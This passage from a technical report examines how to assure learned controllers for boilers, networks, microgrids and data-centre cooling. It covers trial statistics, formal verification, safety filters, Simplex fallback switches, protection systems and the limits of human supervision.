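The AWS defect could occur only when two Enactors ran at once and one was unusually slow, so a test at normal speed would have missed it. A passed test shows only that a controller behaved acceptably in the cases tried. Statistical evidence supports the broader claim that failures under the conditions of a trial are rarer than some rate. Formal verification proves mathematically that no input within a stated range makes the controller break a stated rule. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021), Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues argue for such proofs because testing can expose flaws in a learned policy but cannot rule them out.

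### How long a failure-free trial has to be

Suppose a controller fails at a constant rate of q failures per hour, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance of seeing none in t hours is

P(no failure) = e^(−q·t)

If a controller fails at a constant rate of q per hour, its chance of running for t hours without failing drops to 5 per cent when q·t is about 3. After t failure-free hours, engineers can therefore rule out any rate above 3/t with 95 per cent confidence. To show that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 hours, they need 30,000 failure-free hours, or 3.4 years. If it fails once during the trial, they need about 47,000 hours in total. Even a controller that averages one failure in 100,000 hours has a 26 per cent chance of failing during a 30,000-hour trial.

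The table applies the formula to trials from earlier sections, on the assumption that no failure occurred.

| Trial | Time per controller | Failure rate it could rule out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepThermal's published boiler tests | About 8 hours in total | More than one in 3 hours |
| BCOOLER, at each site | Three months | More than one a month |
| Puffer in 2019 | About 2.6 years of video | More than one in 10 months |
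| Trial for the 10,000-hour target | 3.4 years | More than one in 14 months |

This assumption is optimistic, because BCOOLER did not always stay within its limits and video stalled for some Puffer viewers. These trials were designed to compare average performance, which takes far less time than measuring rare failures.

The calculation also assumes the controller stays the same. If engineers retrain a boiler policy every three months, each version runs for about 2,200 hours, only enough to rule out failure rates above about one a month. They can count the hours of earlier versions only if they have reason to believe retraining left the rare failures unchanged.

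Running many copies of a controller at once shortens testing, since a hundred turbines accumulate 30,000 hours in 12.5 days. But those days may not include a storm or ice, and copies of one policy can fail together, so the hours are weaker evidence of reliability than the same number spread over several years.

### Simulation and parallel running

The simplified reactor model that Lim and colleagues used could simulate 30,000 hours in less than a second. But a failure rate measured this way would be for the model, not the real reactor. If the model leaves out the cause of a failure, that failure will never appear, however long the simulation runs.

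Simulation is more useful for conditions that are rare but known. Suppose a link loses most of its capacity in 0.1 per cent of hours, and a controller fails in 2 per cent of simulated hours with that loss. These conditions would then cause 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002 failures per hour, or one every 50,000 hours. A few thousand simulated hours with the loss would be enough to estimate the 2 per cent failure rate, but the 0.1 per cent has to come from field records. If the link actually loses capacity in 1 per cent of hours, the conditions cause one failure every 5,000 hours. REGUARD's search for high regret finds harmful conditions but doesn't estimate how often they occur.

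Engineers can also feed live measurements to a controller and record its decisions without carrying them out. This parallel running shows how the policy responds to missing readings, wrong units and sensor drift, and how often it would have requested a setting outside its limits. It can't show what the policy's decisions would have caused. If the policy would have lowered a boiler's oxygen from 3 to 2.5 per cent, the records contain only what happened at 3. Its next decision also starts from conditions the existing controller produced, so the test doesn't show how the policy's mistakes could build up.

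How much parallel running reveals about a controller depends on the task. In traffic engineering, engineers can use recorded demands to calculate how heavily the proposed traffic splits would have loaded each link, because the splits barely affect demand. Parallel running reveals little about how a congestion controller would perform, because the controller's own packets create much of the queue it responds to.

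### How a solver checks a policy

A trained policy is a fixed function, so engineers can analyse it mathematically. In the most common design, each neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. For any given pattern of active and inactive neurons, the whole network is linear and easy to analyse. But n neurons can have up to 2^n such patterns, or about 280 trillion for 48 neurons. To check the policy, an engineer gives a solver a range of inputs and a forbidden output. The solver eliminates most of the patterns in large groups, and it either finds an input in the range that produces the forbidden output, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

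Eliyahu and colleagues built a tool called whiRL that applies this method to policies for computer systems. To cover k decisions in a row, whiRL joins k copies of the neural network and shifts the history of measurements by one interval from each copy to the next. They checked four properties of Aurora. In all four, latency stayed within 1 per cent of its minimum, which means the queue was almost empty.

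| Packet loss | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Doesn't keep the same rate for ever | No violation within 10 steps |
| None | Eventually speeds up | Violated: can slow to the minimum rate and stay there |
| At least half | Slows down at once | Violated: can hold its rate |
| At least half | Eventually slows down | No violation within 8 steps |

The first three checks took seconds. The last took hours for seven or eight steps, and the solver had not finished nine steps after 24 hours. The solver could not handle Aurora's original neurons, so the researchers replaced them and retrained the network. The results apply to this variant of Aurora.

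Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed the limit on the number of steps. Their version of the tool searches for any k consecutive states in which the policy fails to take the required action, wherever the run began. If no such sequence exists, the policy must take that action at least once in every k steps, however long it runs. With k set to 5, proving that Aurora eventually slows down under heavy loss took about 4.5 hours.

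Amir and colleagues also report a proof that Aurora eventually speeds up when conditions are excellent, but Eliyahu and colleagues found that property violated. Both papers describe a 48-neuron network with ten intervals of history, and Amir and colleagues state that they used the earlier formulation. Either the network or the formula changed between the studies, or one result is wrong. An operator who relies on a proof should therefore also check which network and formula the solver received.

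A proof for one trained network doesn't apply to another with the same design. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora to about the same reward and found that the patterns of packet loss that made them fail to slow down differed between copies. Failure depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest recent loss measurements in some copies and on the absolute level of those measurements in others.

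### Properties over whole ranges

whiRL's user has to choose the conditions to check and know the right action in advance. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, call these point properties, although some of whiRL's inputs do vary within a range. Their own tool, diffRL, compares the policy's action for one set of measurements, x, with its action for a slightly different set, x + s. The requirement is

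f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

for every x in the operating range and every permitted change s. The function f measures the difference between the two actions, and d is the largest acceptable difference.

For robustness, each measurement may shift by up to ε in either direction, and f(a, b) = |a − b|. The property then holds if no small disturbance changes the action by more than d. For monotonicity, only the chosen measurement rises, and f(a, b) = a − b if the action should not fall in response. A video player, for instance, should not choose a much lower bitrate because its connection has become faster. (The paper's general formula for monotonicity has the opposite sign, but its Aurora example uses this one.)

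diffRL places two copies of the network side by side and, for policies that choose from a list of actions, sends the solver a separate query for each forbidden pair of actions. Pensieve has six bitrates. Zangooei and colleagues forbade a fall of three or more levels, which gives six queries. A policy with 30 actions needed up to 210. They allowed each solver 600 seconds per query, so 210 queries could occupy one solver for 35 hours if all of them timed out.

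The most striking violation came from CMARS, a policy that divides a mobile network's radio capacity between groups of users. In a nearly idle network, changing the inputs by no more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised one group's allocation from 3 of the 30 blocks of capacity to 29. Random testing would probably miss a jump that occurs over such a small range of inputs. At such low load, the direct harm would mostly be wasted capacity, which the policy is meant to avoid.

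For Aurora, three solvers proved all three properties over the middle 70 per cent of each input's range. Over the full ranges, one solver found violations of all three properties and the other two ran out of time. Because Aurora had nine inputs in this study, the proofs cover only 0.7⁹, or about 4 per cent, of the possible input combinations. Trimming the ends of each range also presumably excludes the empty queue and the loss-free path, which are ordinary conditions for a sender.

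Network size also limits the method. Zangooei and colleagues trained two versions of Pensieve, one with about 103,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) and one with about 27,000. The two earned nearly the same reward, but the smaller one left about 45 per cent fewer queries unresolved. An operator who wants proofs therefore has a reason to choose the smallest network that performs well. They also checked Pensieve at several stages of training. Some properties that held at one stage failed later, so a retrained controller needs new proofs as well as new trial hours.

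### Faulty and falsified measurements

The robustness proof doesn't depend on the cause of a measurement error, so it covers noise, sensor drift and deliberate falsification, provided that no reading is wrong by more than ε. If an oxygen analyser measures from 0 to 10 per cent and ε is 1 per cent of that range, the proof covers errors of up to 0.1 percentage points. It doesn't cover an analyser that reads 0.5 percentage points too high, and a falsified reading could be further off than that.

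Small errors can also add up. Zangooei and colleagues counted a violation for Aurora when a disturbance turned a clear increase in the sending rate into a clear decrease. With Aurora's original step size, the smallest reversal that counted makes the rate fall by 0.6 per cent instead of rising by 0.6 per cent. One such reversal is harmless, but a hundred in a row would cut the sending rate by almost half. Limiting each action therefore does not limit the total effect of a sensor that is always slightly wrong.

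The ε·d requirement should not be very small, because the policy also has to respond to real changes. A policy that always returns the same action is perfectly robust but, as Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge, useless. Engineers have to set ε from the accuracy of the instruments and d from what the equipment can tolerate.

Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, tested Orca under ordinary noise by adding random errors of up to 5 per cent to the delay it observed. Orca's use of the link's capacity fell by as much as 18 per cent. Falsified readings within the same 5 per cent limit could do more damage, because random errors partly cancel out.

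Little comparable work appears to exist on learned controllers for power systems. The closest studies check neural networks that classify operating conditions. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) describes a method for checking networks that label the state of a power system as safe or unsafe. The method either finds a small change in the inputs that produces a wrong label or proves that no such change exists within a continuous range. Even if it proves that every state in a range is labelled "safe", the label may be wrong, because its correctness still depends on the training data.

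In power systems, many combinations of inputs are physically impossible, and a solver without this information may report a violation that could never happen. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) therefore adds the equations of the electrical network to the verification problem and converts the problem to a form that modern solvers accept.

### From the policy to the closed loop

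Control engineers can object that even if a policy is proven monotonic and robust, the system it controls can still behave badly. Each voltage controller in the previous section is monotonic, because it absorbs more reactive power when the voltage rises, and robust, because a small measurement error changes its action only slightly. Yet three of them together can make the voltage swing more and more widely. Delay can also make a single controller overshoot, even if its policy passes both checks.

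Zangooei and colleagues reply that a property proved for every input in a range holds however the system reached that state. This is true of the policy's next action, but it doesn't establish what happens after that action. whiRL also models the environment, but its model for Aurora does little more than shift the history and leave the new measurements unconstrained. The model therefore allows futures that couldn't occur, which keeps the proofs valid but causes some false alarms. The proof that Aurora eventually slows down assumes that the heavy loss continues. It doesn't show that slowing down ends the loss, or that the queue stays short afterwards.

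C3, which its developers later renamed Canopy, brings verification into training. It starts from Orca and adds a rule: if recent queueing delays have all been in the top quarter of their range, the window must not grow, and if they have all been in the bottom quarter, it must not shrink. At each training step, the program passes the whole range of delays through the network and calculates an interval that contains every possible change in the window. The training reward is

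r = (1 − w)·r_Orca + w·D

where r_Orca is Orca's usual reward, D is the share of that interval that obeys the rule, and w is 0.25 in the main version. D gives partial credit, so the policy can improve before it satisfies the rule completely.

The calculated interval is usually too wide. Suppose two neurons both output x, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but if x lies between 0 and 1, the method gives an interval from −1 to 1 because it treats the neurons as independent. Splitting the range of x into five equal parts narrows each interval to between −0.2 and 0.2. C3 uses five parts in training and 50 in evaluation. A certificate is still a valid proof, but a missing certificate doesn't prove a violation, because the interval may include values the network can't output.

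Yang and colleagues tested C3 on 22 emulated links whose capacity varied. It was certain to obey the rule in 50 to 71 per cent of time steps, about two to six times as often as Orca. With buffers of five bandwidth-delay products, its 95th-percentile delay was 29 to 78 per cent lower than Orca's, though it used 7.5 per cent less of the capacity on the most variable links. A separate version trained for robustness used at most 2 per cent less of the link in the noise test. During training, Orca's compliance with the rule fell as its ordinary reward rose, which supports including the rule.

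These results are an improvement, but they answer only part of the objection. Between 29 and 50 per cent of steps had no full certificate. The program varied only the delay and kept the other measurements at the values observed in the test, so the certificates apply to conditions that those 22 links happened to produce. The rule is also weak, because a policy that never changes its window obeys it even if the queue never drains. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that C3 can't yet handle properties of a sequence of actions, which would require a model of the network and strong assumptions about it.

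In *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2024), Yang, Zheng and Chen alternate between training and verification, stopping only when the policy performs well and the solver has proved every property. They tested the method on six standard control tasks, which are much simpler than a boiler or a shared network path. A similar proof for a power plant's closed loop would need a plant model with a known limit on its errors, including errors during faults, and the salt-cooled reactor's governor had no such model.

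## Limits and fallback while the controller runs

No such proof exists for a boiler or a shared network path, so operators also need devices that limit what a learned controller can do while it runs. The table lists four.

| Device | What it does | What its designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bounds | Keep every action within a set range | A range that is acceptable in every state |
| Safety filter | Changes an action predicted to break a limit | The current state and a model of what the action will do |
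| Switch to a fallback controller | Gives control to a conventional controller when the learned one seems unreliable | A sign of unreliability, and a fallback that can recover from the present state |
| Independent protection system | Shuts down or disconnects equipment that passes a hard limit | Its own measurement of the hazard, and a safe state to shut down into |

### Fixed bounds

A fixed bound needs no model, but it has to suit every state of the system. Orca's policy, for instance, can't shrink or enlarge Cubic's window by more than a factor of four. Yang and colleagues recorded a run in which Cubic calculated a window of more than 100 packets to fill a nearly empty link, while the policy kept cutting it to below 50. A cut from 100 to 50 is well within the bound, yet most of the link stayed unused for a long time.

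A much tighter bound would have prevented this, but it would have removed most of what the policy can contribute. The bound also applies to each decision separately, so two consecutive cuts of the maximum size would reduce 100 packets to about 6 if Cubic added nothing in between. The runtime rules of Hè and colleagues avoid part of the problem by narrowing the permitted range only in states classified as dangerous.

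### The smallest change that respects the limit

A safety filter adjusts its restriction to the current state. Let x be that state, a_p the action the policy proposes, and F a model that predicts the limited quantity after the action. The filter chooses the action a that solves

minimise (a − a_p)² subject to F(x, a) ≤ limit

If the proposed action already respects the limit, the filter leaves it alone.

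Suppose a boiler's steam is at 556 °C, the limit is 560 °C, and the model predicts that each unit of action adds 2 °C. The policy outputs an action of 3, which would bring the steam to 562 °C. The largest action that keeps the steam within the limit is (560 − 556) / 2 = 2, so the filter cuts the 3 to 2. But if each unit really adds 2.5 °C, the steam reaches 561 °C, which is over the limit but below the 563.5 °C that the original action would have produced.

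Engineers who know that the true effect is at most 2.5 °C can use that figure in the filter, which then permits an action of only 1.6. They can also require the steam to approach the limit gradually. Let h be the remaining margin, here 560 minus the temperature. A control barrier function is a measure of this kind, with a rule on how fast it may shrink:

h(next) ≥ (1 − α)·h(now)

With α at 0.5, the predicted rise from each action may use up only half the margin. At 556 °C the margin is 4 °C, so the filter permits a predicted rise of 2 °C, which corresponds to an action of 1. If the true effect is 2.5 °C per unit, the steam reaches 558.5 °C, and the next action must be smaller. Without outside disturbances, the steam stays below 560 °C as long as the true effect is less than twice the predicted one. The drawback is that the boiler takes longer to reach the highest permitted steam temperature,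 which is usually the most efficient.

Looking only one step ahead can also be insufficient. Suppose the steam is at 559 °C and will warm by 4 °C unless the controller makes a reduction. The largest permitted reduction, one unit, still leaves it at 561 °C. The filter needed to intervene earlier, while a permitted action could still keep the steam within its limit.

Predictive safety filters therefore plan several steps ahead. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) describes how the filter looks for a series of actions whose predicted states all respect the limits and whose last state lies in a region where the system can remain safe indefinitely. If it finds one and the model is exact, it can always find another at the next step. However, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the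 model can make the filter fail. They propose a second calculation with softened limits, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works. By then the system may already have broken a limit, as it did in the study of the salt-cooled reactor's reference governor.

Finding a suitable barrier function is also difficult. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (2024) notes that it is especially hard for nonlinear systems with many states and inputs. DeepThermal's boilers are such systems. The paper also adds a stability requirement to the filter. Without it, a filter that enforces only the limits would let the steam temperature swing between 520 and 559 °C all day.

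A filter can also change how well a policy performs. In *Towards Safe Load Balancing based on Control Barrier Functions* (2024), learned controllers spread traffic over several paths. Without a filter, their exploration during training congested links and caused the network to reject traffic. Adding a filter let a method that learns only from its current policy's decisions meet the safety limits with nearly optimal delay. A method that also reuses older experience was nearly optimal without the filter, but with it handled delay poorly when demand was high. Engineers should therefore test the policy and filter together.

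### Deciding that a controller is unreliable

A switch lets the learned controller act until a signal suggests that the controller can't be trusted, then hands control to a fallback. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compared three such signals for the video policy Pensieve. The fallback was BBA, the buffer-based rule from the Puffer trial.

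- **Novelty.** A program learns what network speeds looked like in training and flags sequences that differ.
- **Disagreement between policies.** Five policies train on the same data from different random starting weights, and the program measures how far their choices differ.
- **Disagreement between value estimates.** Five networks estimate the future reward of the same policy, and the program measures how far those estimates differ.

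The novelty switch waited for three warnings in a row to avoid reacting to one odd reading. If ordinary conditions triggered a warning 1 per cent of the time, and each warning were independent, three in a row would occur by chance once in a million. Real network speeds change gradually, so false warnings would cluster, and runs of three would be more common than that. Waiting also delays the switch. With four-second chunks of video, three decisions cover 12 seconds, and a boiler controller that acts once a minute would continue for another two minutes after the first warning.

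The researchers used two sets of recorded mobile network speeds, from Norway and Belgium, and four artificial sets. When training and test data came from the same set, Pensieve beat the fallback in all six cases. The versions with a switch performed between the two, because they sometimes switched to the fallback too early, while Pensieve was still doing well.

The other 30 combinations trained Pensieve on one set and tested it on another. In these tests the fallback usually did better than Pensieve, which sometimes did worse than choosing bitrates at random. All three switches improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results. Novelty gave the best average and worst-case results, while disagreement between value estimates gave the best single result. Disagreement between policies was much less useful, and its average result was still worse than random choice. Rotman and colleagues suggest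 that equally good policies can make different choices even in familiar conditions. Because they had set the thresholds so that all three switches performed equally well in those conditions, the policy switch had to allow more disagreement and missed real failures.

The results support switching, but they come from emulation, and only two of the 30 combinations involved moving from one real network to another. The artificial datasets drew each network speed independently, which makes them unusually easy to tell apart from real traffic. Checking the value estimates took about 4 milliseconds per decision, which is negligible for video but would use 40 per cent of the 10 milliseconds Sage has for each decision.

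*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) separates uncertainty due to ordinary randomness, such as clouds passing over solar panels, from uncertainty due to the controller's lack of experience with the present situation. Only the second triggers the fallback, an optimiser that uses equations for the local electricity network, so the system avoids switching every time the weather is changeable. However, a storm that takes the controller outside its training may also damage a line and make the optimiser's equations wrong. If an attacker has falsified the measurements, the optimiser receives the same false values as the controller.

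### A voltage controller with a proven fallback

A switch can calculate whether the fallback could still recover the system, instead of estimating uncertainty. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls this the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor watches an unverified controller and gives control to a verified one before a safety violation.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applied the Simplex architecture to a simulated microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. An RL policy controlled the voltage from the solar panels, which had to stay within 3 per cent of 480 volts. The fallback was a droop controller, a standard type that adjusts voltage in proportion to reactive power.

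The researchers first derived a function h of the microgrid's state that is negative in every unsafe state. Under the droop controller it satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −σ(h)

where σ increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it can fall, so the droop controller can keep the system safe from any state with a positive h. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the switch predicts h one step ahead, assuming the policy's proposed action. It changes to the droop controller if

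predicted h − λ ≤ 0

where λ is the largest possible error from the approximation used in the prediction. It also switches if any variable could leave its operating range within that step. Because h is a polynomial with 41 to 92 terms, the check is quick. Another design, by Musau and others, instead calculates which states an RL controller could reach over a short period, according to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). Damare and colleagues argue that such calculations are much more expensive.

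A test of whether the switch acted too early used a controller that kept raising the voltage in place of the policy. Over 100 runs, the switch acted after 127.4 steps on average. Without it, the voltage passed its limit after 130.2 steps, about 9 milliseconds later. When the switch acted, the voltage was 2.3 volts below the limit, about six times the largest voltage difference found between the equations and the detailed simulator in that configuration.

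In ordinary runs, the policy reached the target voltage in 68 to 81 milliseconds on average, compared with 102 to 116 for the droop controller, and the switch never acted. A search from 100,000 starting states found five to eight from which the policy broke the voltage limit, depending on the configuration. With the switch in place, none of them led to a violation.

The researchers looked for failures and the switch prevented every one they found, which is stronger evidence than good average performance. But the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover measurement noise or unmodelled disturbances, and the switch needs the true state to work. Someone who falsified the readings sent to both the policy and the switch could defeat it. A microgrid also has far fewer variables than a boiler.

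Some good fallback controllers, including many forms of model predictive control, are too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks during operation. This widens the choice of fallback, but the checks still depend on predicting what the equipment will do.

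### Taking over and switching back

A fallback controller takes over the plant in whatever state the learned one leaves it. If a PID loop has been calculating in the background while another controller drove a damper, its integral term may have accumulated a large error, and its first command could move the damper sharply. Engineers prevent this by making the background loop's output follow the damper's actual position.

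*CCAaaS* (2026) describes how Meta encountered a network version of this problem with its platform for data-centre congestion control. Some connections agree at the start to use ECN, a system in which routers mark packets to signal congestion, and the agreement persists even if the sender later changes its congestion controller. Meta's default controller, Cubic, would have treated every mark as a lost packet and slowed down too much, so the engineers adapted it to handle the marks. To withdraw a faulty controller, they load the adapted Cubic, apply it to all existing connections and then remove the faulty one. They use this procedure to reverse a bad software release. It doesn't detect trouble on an individual connection, but a system that switched controllers automatically would also need a compatible fallback.

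*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in the traditional Simplex design, the fallback stays in control permanently once it takes over. This is safe but gives up the learned controller's benefits after one alarm. If the system can switch back but uses the same threshold in both directions, the fallback may restore normal conditions, return control to the learned controller, and have to take over again moments later, and each switch can disturb the equipment.

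The microgrid switch therefore returns control only when h is large enough to stay positive for m more steps at its present rate of change:

h ≥ m·η·|dh/dt|

where η is the length of a step. Raising m from 2 to 4 increased the average time under the droop controller from 7 or 8 steps to between 16 and 19. The researchers also retrained the policy during these periods. With m at 2, it still failed from some of the difficult starting states afterwards, but with m at 3 or 4 it no longer failed from any of them.

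### Does independent protection make bad control harmless?

Plant engineers can argue that they don't need to trust a learned controller if a separate protection system always stops the machine before it causes harm. The controller's mistakes could then waste fuel and cause shutdowns, but they couldn't endanger anyone. This argument assumes that the protection system is truly separate from the controller and covers every hazard, and that shutting down is safe.

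IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, allows a plant to treat its ordinary control system as not safety-related only if that system is separate from and independent of the safety systems. The plant still may not claim that the control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours. For a learned controller, supporting a claim of even that rate would take a failure-free trial of about 34 years.

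ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls. The last arrangement is the relevant one here. The document is a technical report, so it describes methods but does not itself require the safety function to be separate from the AI controller. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023), a presentation on the draft, includes a backup function built without AI, which may simply be a "fail-safe null action".

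Separation between the controller and the protection system is easy to lose. If both rely on a thermometer that reads 10 °C too low, the controller overheats the steam and the protection system doesn't react. They might also share a valve that sticks, a power supply or a network connection. A filter or switch that runs on the same computer as the policy and uses the same measurements is useful, but it isn't independent protection.

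Even separate protection sometimes fails. Suppose it fails once in every 100 times it has to act. If the old controller needed it once in ten years, an unprotected event would occur about once in 1,000 years. A learned controller that needs it twice a year raises that to once in 50 years. The plant is then less safe, although the protection system is as reliable as before. Operators should therefore count every protective shutdown as evidence about the controller's safety, even if the shutdown worked.

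The second assumption is also doubtful. Protection systems usually respond to fast, measurable dangers, so they may not trip during years of slightly harsh operation that weaken a boiler tube until it bursts. Engineers also have to foresee a hazard before they can install a measurement for it.

### When shutting down is not safe

The third assumption may fail even inside the plant. A nuclear reactor still produces roughly 6 per cent of its thermal power just after the chain reaction stops. For a 280-megawatt reactor, that is about 17 megawatts of heat, which the plant must keep removing.

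On the grid, disconnecting a large generator leaves the others supplying more power than they receive from their turbines. They slow down, and the frequency falls at an initial rate of

f₀·ΔP / (2·H·S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the lost power and S the capacity of the connected generators. H measures stored rotational energy as the number of seconds for which it could supply that capacity. Suppose a 50-hertz grid has 30,000 megawatts of capacity and an H of 4 seconds. Losing a 1,000-megawatt unit makes the frequency fall by 0.21 hertz per second. At that rate, it would take 4.8 seconds to reach 49 hertz, where automatic systems in continental Europe start to disconnect consumers.

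Normally the frequency never falls to 49 hertz, because grid operators keep reserves for the loss of a large unit, and these start to act within seconds. But if three such units run copies of one policy and shut down together, the frequency falls three times as fast as it would after losing one, and reaches 49 hertz in 1.6 seconds. The reserves may be too slow and too small. Solar panels and many wind turbines connect through electronics that add little or no rotational energy, so a grid with many of them has even less time to respond.

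Disconnecting plants can disturb the grid's voltage as well as its frequency. In the Iberian blackout, the disconnections raised a voltage that was already too high. A shutdown that is safe for one machine can therefore be unsafe for the grid, particularly when the grid is already under stress or the same disturbance affects many plants.

The argument is strongest for a single plant whose controller rarely triggers the protection system, on a grid with ample reserves. Elsewhere, a gentler response should come before shutdown. A fallback controller could hold output steady, or reduce a 1,000-megawatt unit's output by 50 megawatts a minute, which would give the grid operator ten minutes to replace the first 500 megawatts. A cap on how much capacity can disconnect at once, like the one AWS announced for its load balancers, wouldn't suit overspeed protection, because a turbine about to break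 apart has to stop immediately, even if many others have just stopped.

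## What human supervisors can and cannot do

A plant that reduces its output slowly may give the grid operator ten minutes to replace the lost power, but that time only helps if somebody notices the drop and knows what to do. People can supervise a learned controller in three ways. They can approve each action before the equipment carries it out, watch the controller and intervene when something looks wrong, or set limits in advance and audit the results afterwards.

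The practical form of oversight depends partly on the controller's authority. Human approval suits a controller that only advises, such as DeepThermal. People can monitor a controller that changes set-points within limits, and the limits protect the equipment when nobody is watching. A controller that drives equipment directly often acts too quickly for people to follow individual decisions, so supervisors have to rely on limits and audits.

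### The time a person needs

Approval works only if the advice is still right once the operator has judged it and acted on it. Watching works only if harm develops more slowly than the operator responds:

t_notice + t_judge + t_act < t_harm

An operator might need 50 seconds to respond to a simple, familiar problem, assuming 10 seconds to notice it, 30 to judge it and 10 to act. In the Iberian blackout, only 24 seconds passed between the first listed disconnection and the loss of the lines to France and Morocco. An unfamiliar problem can take far longer to judge. During the AWS outage, engineers disabled the automatic transfer 2 hours and 44 minutes after the load-balancer fault was detected.

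The table compares typical decision intervals with these times. For wind turbines, the shorter interval comes from simulations, while commercial turbines usually average the wind direction over roughly one to ten minutes before they turn.

| Task | Time between decisions | Decisions in eight hours | Possible supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion control, one sender | About 50 ms | 576,000 | Limits and audits |
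| Gas turbine tuning | 2 s | 14,400 | Limits and audits; watching for slow changes |
| Boiler advice | 20 to 30 s between records | 960 to 1,440 | All three, if the operator acts on only some of the updates |
| Wind turbine yaw | 10 s to 10 min | 48 to 2,880 | Limits and audits; watching; approval only at the slow end and for a few turbines |
| Data-centre cooling | 5 min | 96 | All three |

Whether a human supervisor can intervene in time depends on how quickly harm develops, as well as on the interval between decisions. An engineer has plenty of time to intervene if GE's turbine tuner raises emissions gradually over a week, but only an automatic protection system can respond in time if the tuner causes violent vibration within seconds.

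Workload also limits approval. Judging and acting take 40 seconds under the assumptions above, so an operator who approved a cooling action every five minutes would spend 64 minutes of an eight-hour shift on approvals. An operator who checked all 30 to 50 settings of a boiler at every record would review at least 28,800 numbers per shift.

### Google's data centres

Google's move from advice to direct control in data-centre cooling is well documented, though it falls outside power generation. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the advice stage. Neural networks predicted the ratio of the building's total energy use to that of its computers. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the program could check its recommendations against the operating limits. The published graph of a typical day of testing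 shows the energy ratio falling when the recommendations were switched on and rising again when they were switched off.

The data centre operators asked for more automation. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the earlier system's advice had taught operators useful practices, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines, but took too much effort and supervision to carry out. In the new version, a cloud-based program reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and sends its chosen actions to the data centre's own control system, which carries them out.

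Before an action reaches the equipment, the program discards low-confidence options and checks the rest against limits set by the operators. The local control system then applies its own limits. The cloud program and the site stay in constant communication. The system monitors itself for violations and, if it breaks a limit, automatically and gradually moves to a neutral state. Conventional rules are available as a backup, and operators can override the program or end its control at any time. The operators therefore stopped approving each action and instead set the limits and watched the system.

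Gamble and Gao report that the improvement over the period before AI control grew from 12 to about 30 per cent in nine months. This 2018 figure can't be compared directly with the 2016 figure, a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy when the system only gave advice. The 2018 figure measures energy per unit of cooling, averaged over time, while the 2016 figure comes from a test of total cooling energy. Google had also deliberately narrowed the range of actions permitted under direct control. The nine months ran from autumn to summer, and one operator praised the system's use of cold winter conditions, so some of the growth may be seasonal.

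It is uncertain whether this system used RL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count it as RL without a public primary source that confirms an RL controller. But Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, describe the core of BCOOLER's RL algorithm as similar to this system.

### Supervising BCOOLER

Luo and colleagues describe how people supervised BCOOLER at its two commercial sites. The conventional controller was in charge by default, and the site's equipment accepted BCOOLER's commands only after an operator had turned on a switch. Control returned automatically to the conventional rules if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. The developers and Trane could also disable BCOOLER if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and Trane then had to turn the switch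 back on by hand. The microgrid switch, by contrast, returned control to the learned policy without human approval.

The engineers also had to check BCOOLER's model, which they retrained every day. Early versions largely ignored the actions and predicted energy use from the conditions. Their prediction errors were still small because the conventional controller had rarely varied its actions, so the ordinary accuracy score didn't reveal the fault.

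The engineers found it by testing the model against a few dozen relationships that cooling specialists knew to be true. At one site, for example, running two chillers used more energy than running one when the building needed 200 tons of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts), but less when it needed 800. A combined score on these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. Such testing suits human supervisors well because they can apply their knowledge of the equipment without responding within seconds.

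Individual actions were harder to judge. The chillers' own sensors sometimes read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. BCOOLER learned that it could set the chillers to 47 °F and still get water at 45 °F in the pipe. An operator who saw only the set-point might have stopped a correct action. But if a technician had then recalibrated the chillers' sensors, the same set-point could have produced water at 47 °F, above the limit, and an operator who had learned to trust that set-point would not have intervened.

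### Over-trust

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. A related problem, complacency, occurs when people monitor an automated system less often than they should and miss its failures. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews evidence that complacency affects experts as well as novices and is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment, people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. Making a controller more reliable may therefore reduce failures but make each remaining one harder for its supervisor to catch.

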